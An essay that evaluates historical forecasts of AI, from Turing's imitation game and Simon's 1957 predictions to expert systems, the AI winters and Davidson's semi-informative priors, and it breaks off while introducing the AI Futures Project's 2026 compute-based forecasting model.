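People were forecasting AI decades before anyone could fit a scaling law. Many of the dates they predicted have now passed, so we can score their forecasts. Scoring them takes more than checking the dates, because a forecaster can be right by luck, or right about a milestone that turns out to mean much less than expected.

### Turing's fifty years

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and has to say which is which. Turing (1950) forecast that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Ordinary computers had that much storage by 2000, but no program could play that well.

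Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the game with language models in 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) reports that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when the researchers had told it what sort of character to play, and in 36% of games without those instructions. The second result is much less impressive, but interrogators were still right only 64% of the time, which is within Turing's limit. Interrogators did better against the slightly older GPT-4o and against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

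On this evidence Turing was about 25 years early. Two weaker pieces of evidence could support a shorter delay. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly fooled a third of its judges, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and judges are likely to excuse a foreign child's mistakes. *Who are you?* (2026) also cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted with a person or a language model and recognised the models only 60% of the time, but those chats lasted two minutes rather than Turing's five. Turing's storage estimate was further off. Llama 3.1, which interrogators in San Diego chose as the human 56% of the time when it played a character, has 405 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, that is about 6,500 times his figure.

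Turing's forecast is also easier to meet than his test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that Turing never offered 70% as a pass mark. His criterion was whether interrogators are wrong as often with the computer as with a man imitating a woman, and he set no time limit. When Temtsin's group removed the limit, GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one interrogator in 37 games. But that model dates from 2023, and longer games don't necessarily expose newer ones. In a 15-minute version of the San Diego experiment, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 in only 41% of games.

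Turing expected the harder version of his test to take much longer. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. That means 2052 at the earliest, and at the moment his forecast looks more likely to prove too slow than too fast.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

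Herbert Simon made four predictions in a talk in November 1957 and gave each ten years to come true. He and Allen Newell published the talk the next year.

| Prediction | Year it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts |
| A computer will write music that critics find to have considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s |
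| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet |

The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, and the achievement meant less than Simon's generation had expected. The first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, according to a history of the period quoted by Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. But Deep Blue won mainly by search, and its victory brought general intelligence little closer.

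Simon and Newell had some reason for optimism about theorems, since their own program had proved dozens of known results in logic by 1956. The first plausible success came in 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, though few mathematicians would have called it one of their most important problems. The results of 2026 were clearly important. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On the strict reading, Simon's prediction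 therefore came true 59 years late.

Nobody can say exactly when the music prediction came true, because the answer depends on which critics one asks. In the 1990s David Cope's program composed pieces in the style of Bach that some audiences mistook for real Bach, but it worked by recombining fragments of works by the composers it imitated. In psychology, Rumelhart and McClelland's neural networks were theories in the form of programs, and psychologists now talk freely about memory stores and processing, but most psychological theories are still expressed in words or statistics.

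### The peak of the hype

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and 1973. In those years, several leading researchers wrote that machines might match people within a few decades. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, guessed in 1962 that machines would begin rapidly improving themselves around 1978. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as coming soon, partly because they had learned from these failures.

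But Muehlhauser also found that some of the best-known quotations are unreliable. The worst is from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gave Turing's first name as "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey moving in ways that researchers who worked on it said the reporter never saw.

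Muehlhauser has a weaker case about Simon's famous line from 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The quotation seems to represent Simon's forecast fairly. Muehlhauser notes that Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at accounts and twice as good at digging, it makes sense to put the machine on accounts and the person on digging. Simon himself distinguished between what machines could do technologically and what people would do economically. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Simon also wrote in 1960 that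 machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

Not everyone shared the optimism. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky said there that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as the 704. Shannon's contribution has held up best. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which many components work in parallel and none has an easily described function. He expected the hardware within a decade, but thought that the design might take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he added that he didn't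 expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed the optimists after fifteen hours but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after forty. He admits that he is judging with hindsight.

### Always about twenty years away

Good's forecasts changed as he got older. In 1959 he expected a really useful artificial brain in about 20 years. The date he gave in 1962 was 16 years away, and the date he gave in 1970 was 24 years away.

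In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found the same habit on a larger scale. They analysed 95 published forecasts of human-level AI, and more than a third predicted it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts' forecasts were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient for forecasters because the date is close enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to hold them to it soon.

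The sample is narrower than it looks. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who read the same mailing lists don't arrive at their dates independently. The pattern also can't show that a new forecast of twenty years is wrong, because someone who predicts twenty years every year will eventually be right.

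Surveys avoid some of this, because they also reach researchers who would never publish a forecast. In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022. ChatGPT came out that year, but it was far from matching an adult at everything. So only the largest group has not yet been shown to be wrong, and even at the height of the hype, most respondents did not expect human-level AI within two decades.

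In recent surveys, forecasts have moved earlier instead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describe the newest large survey they know of, which took place in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and the 13-year change suggests that respondents had badly underestimated how soon such systems would arrive.

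The same survey gives reason to doubt any of its dates. Its median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years after the date it gave for machines outperforming people at every task. Sarma's group explains that automation requires deployment as well as ability, but 69 years would be a very long time for employers not to adopt machines that do the work better. More likely, many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. The RAND report also says that asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the median by ten to fifteen years.

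### Forecasts from hardware

A few forecasters ignored opinion in the field and extrapolated trends in computing power. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three used this method. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose work computer vision came closest to copying:

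- the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second
- a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection
- matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second
- the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ a second

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach about 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s, and they did. A graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 can do nearly that many. He also argued that AI had made little progress for decades because its programs ran on computers that could do only about a million instructions a second. This explanation fits the history of neural networks well.

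But Moravec's estimate left out most of the computation needed for learning. A machine of that speed running for twenty years, about as long as a person takes to grow up, would do about 6 × 10²² operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 1,500 times as many. He was right about the hardware, but he hadn't allowed for two things that roughly cancelled out. Today's models learn far less efficiently than people do, but they still arrived in the decade he predicted because companies bought chips by the tens of thousands.

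Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, was too optimistic about hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for the brain. A $700 graphics card from 2020 did about 3 × 10¹³, several hundred times fewer. He also expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. The San Diego result would put him ahead of schedule, but his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a stricter version of the test, with interviews lasting hours. If he wins, the graphics card's speed still shows that his argument should have used a different price or a different estimate of the brain. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was less specific. In 1993 he forecast superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, as Haigh recounts in *Artificial Intelligence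 Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM.

In a 2009 blog post, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg gave a distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he still gave 2028 about an even chance. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. He defines this as an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can, which is less than outperforming everyone at everything.

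Legg also gave Patel the best reasons of the three. He had read Kurzweil around 2001 and concluded that compute and data would grow exponentially for decades. He expected this to make methods that could use large amounts of both more and more valuable, giving people a growing incentive to find them. This describes the transformer's success well. It also treats new ideas as a result of growth in compute and data, rather than as something that already existed and was waiting for that growth, so Legg could make his forecast without knowing which idea would win.

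Dozens of forecasts have been published over a century, so a few were bound to land near the right year, whatever it turns out to be. Legg took part of his argument from Kurzweil, so their forecasts don't count as two independent successes. And 2028 hasn't arrived yet. Still, forecasts based on computing power have so far done better than Simon's and Minsky's, which relied on how quickly their own programs were improving.

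### Expert systems

The boom of the 1980s was about something narrower than human-level AI. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them. A system for repairing cars might have these two rules:

- if the engine won't turn over and the lights are dim, the battery is flat
- if the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it

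In forward chaining, the inference engine starts from the known facts and applies any rule whose conditions they satisfy. If the car's lights are dim and its engine is dead, the first rule adds the fact that the battery is flat. That fact and the battery's age then trigger the second rule. In backward chaining, the inference engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as "replace the battery", and prompts the user for the facts needed to establish it.

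"Knowledge engineers" got the rules by interviewing experts, tested the rules on cases, and went back to the experts when the system made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group built the blood-infection program Mycin this way, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional. The most persuasive example was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, reports that XCON's first version had 480 rules and that DEC put the savings from XCON and a related system at more than $40 million a year.

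Governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as a threat to American industry. The United States responded with a research consortium and the military's Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain responded with its Alvey programme.

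The consortium took on Douglas Lenat's Cyc, the boldest project of the period. Expert systems had no knowledge outside their speciality, so a car-repair system with the two rules above would recommend a new battery for a car at the bottom of a lake. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, but it never became able to teach itself from books, partly because nobody managed to make so much knowledge consistent. Language models instead acquired their common sense by reading, without anyone writing down the rules.

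By the late 1980s the limits of expert systems were plain. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists several: they gave unreliable answers near the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly and cost a lot to maintain. They also tended to automate only a small part of a job. A diagnostic program, for example, saved doctors little time because diagnosis takes up little of their day. Maintenance was the worst problem for the companies that bought these systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford to hire experts to maintain software meant to replace experts.

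### One winter or two

Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. An archived encyclopedia entry, *AI winter*, dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. It links the first to a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, after which Britain withdrew most of its support for AI, and to cuts by the American military's research agency, DARPA.

Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. The British research council commissioned Lighthill to justify ending support for one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred DARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, a change that affected much more than AI. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and the few laboratories that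 had relied on large military grants may well have suffered, but the field as a whole was growing. Haigh suggests that the field remembers the cuts so well because people from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

Nobody disputes that the second AI winter happened. Drew McDermott of Yale warned of it in 1984, at the height of the boom, describing a worst case in which military vehicles failed to drive themselves, Japan's Fifth Generation computing project came to nothing and every start-up failed. Much of this came true. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and Japan gave up its project's original goals in the 1990s. The market for computers built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications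 of the ACM, that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

Much of the technology outlived the companies that sold it. Database systems absorbed rule-based processing, programmers in the 1990s sold the same idea as "business logic", and rules became central to network security. A company still develops and licenses Cyc. DARPA's money for the failed vehicle also paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University that helped later self-driving cars. Language models contain hardly any of this technology. The winter may have helped neural networks indirectly, because once researchers lost faith in rules, they had more room to try statistical methods.

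### Whether the parallel holds

Senator compares the present boom with the one in the 1980s. Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion a year in 1985. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, which is more than eighty times as much after adjusting for inflation. The main AI conference in the United States had eight papers with "expert" in the title in 1980, and 264 with "large language model" or its abbreviation in 2025. He sees three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, as with expert systems; realism, in which a technology becomes one useful component among others; and "explosion", in which it meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism but does not rule out explosion. He wrote the paper soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so it does not cover later progress.

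Andreessen answers such comparisons by saying that AI now works. That isn't enough on its own, since XCON also worked and DEC could point to the money it saved. The 1980s boom also had its own version of the backlog argument. In 1984, according to a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and Roger Schank said that expert systems relied largely on methods from the 1960s, which cheaper computers had finally made usable. They meant this as a criticism, while Andreessen says much the same about neural networks as a reason for confidence, so the age of the ideas can't be what separates a lasting boom from a temporary one.

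A better reason to expect a different outcome is that a language model gets better at many subjects at once when its developers spend more on compute and data. A faster computer ran an expert system's rules faster but did not add any. Each new subject required more interviews, and each new rule could conflict with the old ones, so costs rose as the system grew. Developers now pay specialists to write training material, which brings back some of the old expense, but a model can apply what it learns from one specialist's examples to questions the specialist never considered.

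AI also has a much wider range of uses now. Haigh's 2025 column contrasts last century's AI, which people rarely used outside the laboratory, with today's, which the big technology companies use throughout their businesses. He still scorned language models, calling them "engines of bullshit", and thought that writing one word after another made them unlikely to produce new ideas. The proofs of 2026 have made that objection out of date.

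Investors could still lose money. Expert systems failed as a business even though they saved DEC money, and telecommunications companies went bankrupt in the crash after the 1990s boom even though their technology kept improving. A crash would affect timelines mainly by limiting compute. If developers could no longer raise money for larger training runs, progress would lose the input that has contributed most to it, however well existing models worked.

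## Estimating the date of AGI from the length of the search

Simon, Moravec and the other early forecasters relied on what they knew about programs or chips. A simpler argument relies only on history. People have been trying to build a general intelligence since 1956 and have failed every year, so the chance of success in any one year is probably low, though it is hard to estimate how low.

Dividing successes by attempts gives 0/65 for the years up to 2021, which would mean that AGI can never happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the mirror image of this problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in a row don't make a fourth one certain. His answer, the rule of succession, is

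chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule follows from assuming that the chance of success is the same on every trial and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

If each year of AI research is a trial, 65 failures give a chance of 1/67, or 1.5%, for 2022. For a longer period, one multiplies the chances of failure. The chance of failing in 2022 is 66/67, the chance of then failing in 2023 is 67/68, and so on to 2036. Nearly everything cancels:

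66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 66/81

The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 15/81, or about 19%.

### Why Laplace's rule overestimates the chance

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained why this figure is too high in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (March 2021). In 1956, before any failures, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew then that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, and even the very optimistic Dartmouth proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems from ten people working for two months.

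The high starting point also inflates later estimates, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson gives the example of guessing that a month-old building will stand for only one more month, which is silly because we know how long buildings usually last.

The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. If a trial is a month, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, and if a trial is two years, the chance falls to 83%.

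### A lower starting point

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the user choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is p, then after n failures

chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m trials is m / (1/p + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which p is 1/2. Davidson's preferred value is 1/300 a year, which is like adding 299 imaginary failures to the record instead of one. It implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

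The table applies the formula to the 15 years from 2022 to 2036. The last column starts the count in 2012, for anyone who thinks the serious search began with AlexNet.

| Chance in the first year | 65 failures since 1956 | 9 failures since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 15/81 ≈ 19% | 15/25 = 60% |
| 1/300 (Davidson) | 15/379 ≈ 4% | 15/323 ≈ 5% |

The result depends mostly on the assumed first-year chance. Someone who starts at 1/2 would be very surprised by the 65 failures, which cut the yearly chance to 1/67. For someone who starts at 1/300, the same failures cut it only to 1/365, because a person who expects a search to take centuries learns little from its first 65 years. For the same reason, the start date hardly matters in the bottom row.

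Davidson counts 64 years without AGI to the end of 2020, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI in the next 16 years. Starting the count in 2000 instead raises the chance to 4.8%. He chose 2000 as a late start date because it is around when $1 billion could first buy a computer as fast as he estimates the brain to be. He also considers the objection that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would cut the chance to about 0.2%, but ancient years saw far less technological progress than modern ones. When he weights the years by progress, the centuries before 1956 add up to only 139 trials, and the chance is 3.1%.

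His full formula also has a setting for how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Values within the range he considers reasonable lower the estimate from 4.2% to no lower than 3.6%.

### Where 1/300 comes from

No one can observe the probability that AGI would arrive in 1956, so Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases. He calls the argument from each group fairly weak.

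He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build, and lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. A first-year chance of 1/50 would fit this record, since it implies roughly even odds within 50 years. But the list leaves out projects that failed, a problem that also affects tables of the delays before AI's successful ideas worked. To allow for that, and for the possibility that AGI is unusually hard, he also gives a conservative estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance within a century.

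The other groups mostly set upper limits. Suppose scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and the expected number to arrive within a decade is below 0.5. By simple arithmetic, the yearly chance for each should be below about 1/200, but Davidson uses a looser limit of 1/100. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that AGI's yearly chance should be below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year, a figure Davidson considers the best supported by data but the least relevant.

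He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. If the count starts in 1956, this gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. The range is wide, and someone else could reasonably choose different comparisons and get a different range.

### Counting research and compute instead of years

Years are an imperfect measure of effort because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far and, separately, as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single system.

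Fast growth in AI research makes the long record of failure weaker evidence than it seems. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before his study. If AI research grows at that rate, the 16 years to 2036 would contain more than four times as much research as the 64 years from 1956 to 2020.

He counts percentage increases rather than researcher-years because discoveries tend to get harder to make. He uses a standard economic model of research,

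dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research, and economic history suggests that it is below 1. Solving the equation gives

A = k · R^(1/(1 − φ))

where R is the total research so far and k is another constant. If φ is 0.5, A grows with the square of R, so 1% more research always brings about 2% more technology, whether the field has done a thousand researcher-years or a million. If every 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, every 1% increase in total research is too.

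To set the first-trial chance, he assumed that 1/300 a year was right for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. A field growing by 11% gets through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases each year. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40:

40 / (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

That is twice the calendar-year figure. The increase is less than 2.5-fold because faster growth means more failed attempts in the past as well as more chances to succeed in the future.

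To account for compute, Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He based this on OpenAI's finding that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score on an image test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research roughly doubled. He counts nearly 59 doublings from the compute that $1 bought in 1956 to the compute used for GPT-3, which he says cost $4.6 million. At the recent growth rate for notable models, about 4.1-fold a year, 59 doublings would take 29 years instead of the 64 they took.

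The result is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He then averaged in some estimates based on biology. One of these assumes a 50% chance of AGI once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. This raised his central figure for compute to 15%.

| Trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
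|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(All figures are for AGI by 2036. The central and high figures for compute already give half their weight to a late start.)

His overall estimate gives each definition an initial weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to how well each view predicted the failures. This gives a chance of AGI of about 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) uses the same distribution to calculate that the chance reaches 10% around 2044.

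If we allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible, greater optimism at the start can lead to a lower forecast later, because many years of failure suggest that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, initially gave it a 1/10 chance each year. By 2020, the failures would have raised the chance of impossibility to 67% and left a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who started with the same 20% but a 1/100 chance each year would have ended up at 6.3%.

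### The missing first trial

The most basic criticism is that AI research doesn't consist of trials. One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of the explainer on the forum LessWrong, argued that AGI has no clear-cut first trial and that the method is "not even 'semi-informative', it is useless". The commenter has a point, because when years count as trials, the formula makes the first year the most likely one for AGI to arrive, even though nobody in 1957 had any chance of building it.

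Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it now has little effect on the estimate. He tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, so the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

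That test assumes that nobody knows how many requirements remain. If three independent requirements were still unmet after 64 years, even Laplace's rule would give only a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance of meeting all three. Sceptics therefore make a much stronger case by naming three missing abilities and showing that progress on one doesn't help with the others than by only pointing to the length of the search.

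Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suspected that Davidson was counting the same evidence twice. We know that AGI is highly ambitious because people have failed to build it for 65 years, so Davidson would be double counting if he chose a low first-trial chance for that reason and then lowered it again for the failures. Davidson replied that a machine able to do nearly all human work would have seemed ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too low. I. J. Good's guess of 20 years and Simon's guess of ten years for chess suggest that well-informed people at the time would have chosen a higher figure, though their record is a poor reason to adopt it.

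### What the estimate is for

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much compute they used and whether they built AGI, but nothing about what their programs could do. He wanted to know what this person should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive, as a starting point to adjust using everything else we know.

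The method is most useful for testing the argument that AGI must be far off because decades of research have failed to produce it. The record since 1956 can't by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must either have expected, before the search began, that it would take many centuries, or have other evidence. The record is stronger evidence against being very confident that AGI is near, because people who are that confident need to explain why the same confidence would have been wrong in 1970.

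But this method leaves out how close current AI systems seem to be to AGI, which most people would consider the best evidence. Davidson says his near-term figures are too high because the systems of 2021 were plainly not close to AGI. He mentioned writing a novel, running a company and conducting scientific research as tasks that AI was far from doing well. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

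### Adding the evidence of 2021 to 2026

Updated only for the years that have passed, the formula now gives a lower chance of AGI by 2036 than it did in 2021. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 years of failure, with ten left until 2036. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the result is 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. It would be the same if AI had not improved at all since GPT-3. But since then, developers have trained models to reason, and AI has found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Because the formula doesn't account for this progress, it shouldn't settle the estimate alone.

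Measuring trials by growth in compute captures a little more of the recent progress. Davidson's central forecast assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $1 billion and that compute would become 100 times cheaper, which together imply about 14 doublings from GPT-3. The largest runs of 2025, at about 10²⁶ FLOP, were already more than eight doublings above GPT-3, so developers completed over half the expected trials in five years. But each of those trials still counts as a failure, however much the models improved.

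One way to include the visible progress is to ask which dates it makes implausible. At 1/300 a year, most of the probability lies centuries ahead. That was reasonable for the person in isolation, but it is much harder to believe for someone who has seen the models of 2026. Suppose the evidence convinced a forecaster that AGI will arrive within 50 years, or within 25, but said nothing else about the date. One then divides the chance for the next ten years by the chance for the whole period:

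| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, from 70 failures alone | If AGI is certain by 2076 | If AGI is certain by 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 21% | 41% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 22% | 42% |
| 1/2 | 12% | 30% | 47% |

The highest figure is about 13 times the lowest in the first column of results, but nearly equal to it in the last. Once a forecaster has good reason to set a latest date for AGI, the forecast depends mostly on that date and hardly at all on what anyone should have believed in 1956. Nobody can be certain of a latest date, but the calculation can easily allow for doubt. A forecaster who starts from 1/300 and is 70% confident of AGI by 2076 multiplies 22% by 0.7 and gets about 15%.

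This is still crude, because evidence about current models also affects which of the remaining years are most likely. Davidson notes that extrapolation is more useful than a prior of this kind when people can measure both their progress and its speed, as with the number of transistors on a chip. People dispute whether progress towards AGI can be measured that well, since no benchmark covers everything a person can do.

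Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same progress twice. Someone who treats each increase in compute as another trial has already raised their probability of AGI soon to account for fast growth in compute, and shouldn't raise it again. Surveys of experts pose a similar problem, because the respondents have seen the same new models as the forecaster. If their median date for AGI becomes earlier after a striking release, a forecaster who has already adjusted for the release should adjust much less for the survey.

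## Forecasts in 2026 and the supply of new ideas

A prior like Davidson's doesn't account for how much current models can do. The most detailed forecasts of 2026 start from one part of that evidence, which is how much AI already speeds up AI research. They come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within about a year. At the end of 2025 the group published a model that calculates when this might happen. The group has revised its forecasts three times since, and the dates have moved closer each time.

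### From compute to a date

The model's central quantity is effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains with four times as much compute, and its methods now need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold. Training compute depends on money and chips. Software efficiency depends on research, which the model treats as a loop:

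1. Programmers, human or AI, write the code for experiments.
2. The company runs the experiments on the compute it has set aside for them. Extra coding labour helps less and less if this compute stays the same.
3. "Research taste", the judgement of which experiments to run and what the results mean, determines how much the company learns from each one.
4. The findings raise software efficiency, although each further gain takes more work than the last.
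5. The company trains a better model, which writes code faster and has better taste, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters use three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable that the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task, which is close to most definitions of AGI.

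To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it needs, which nobody can measure directly. At first they relied on time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need and extended the trend until it reached that length.

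### Revisions in April and August

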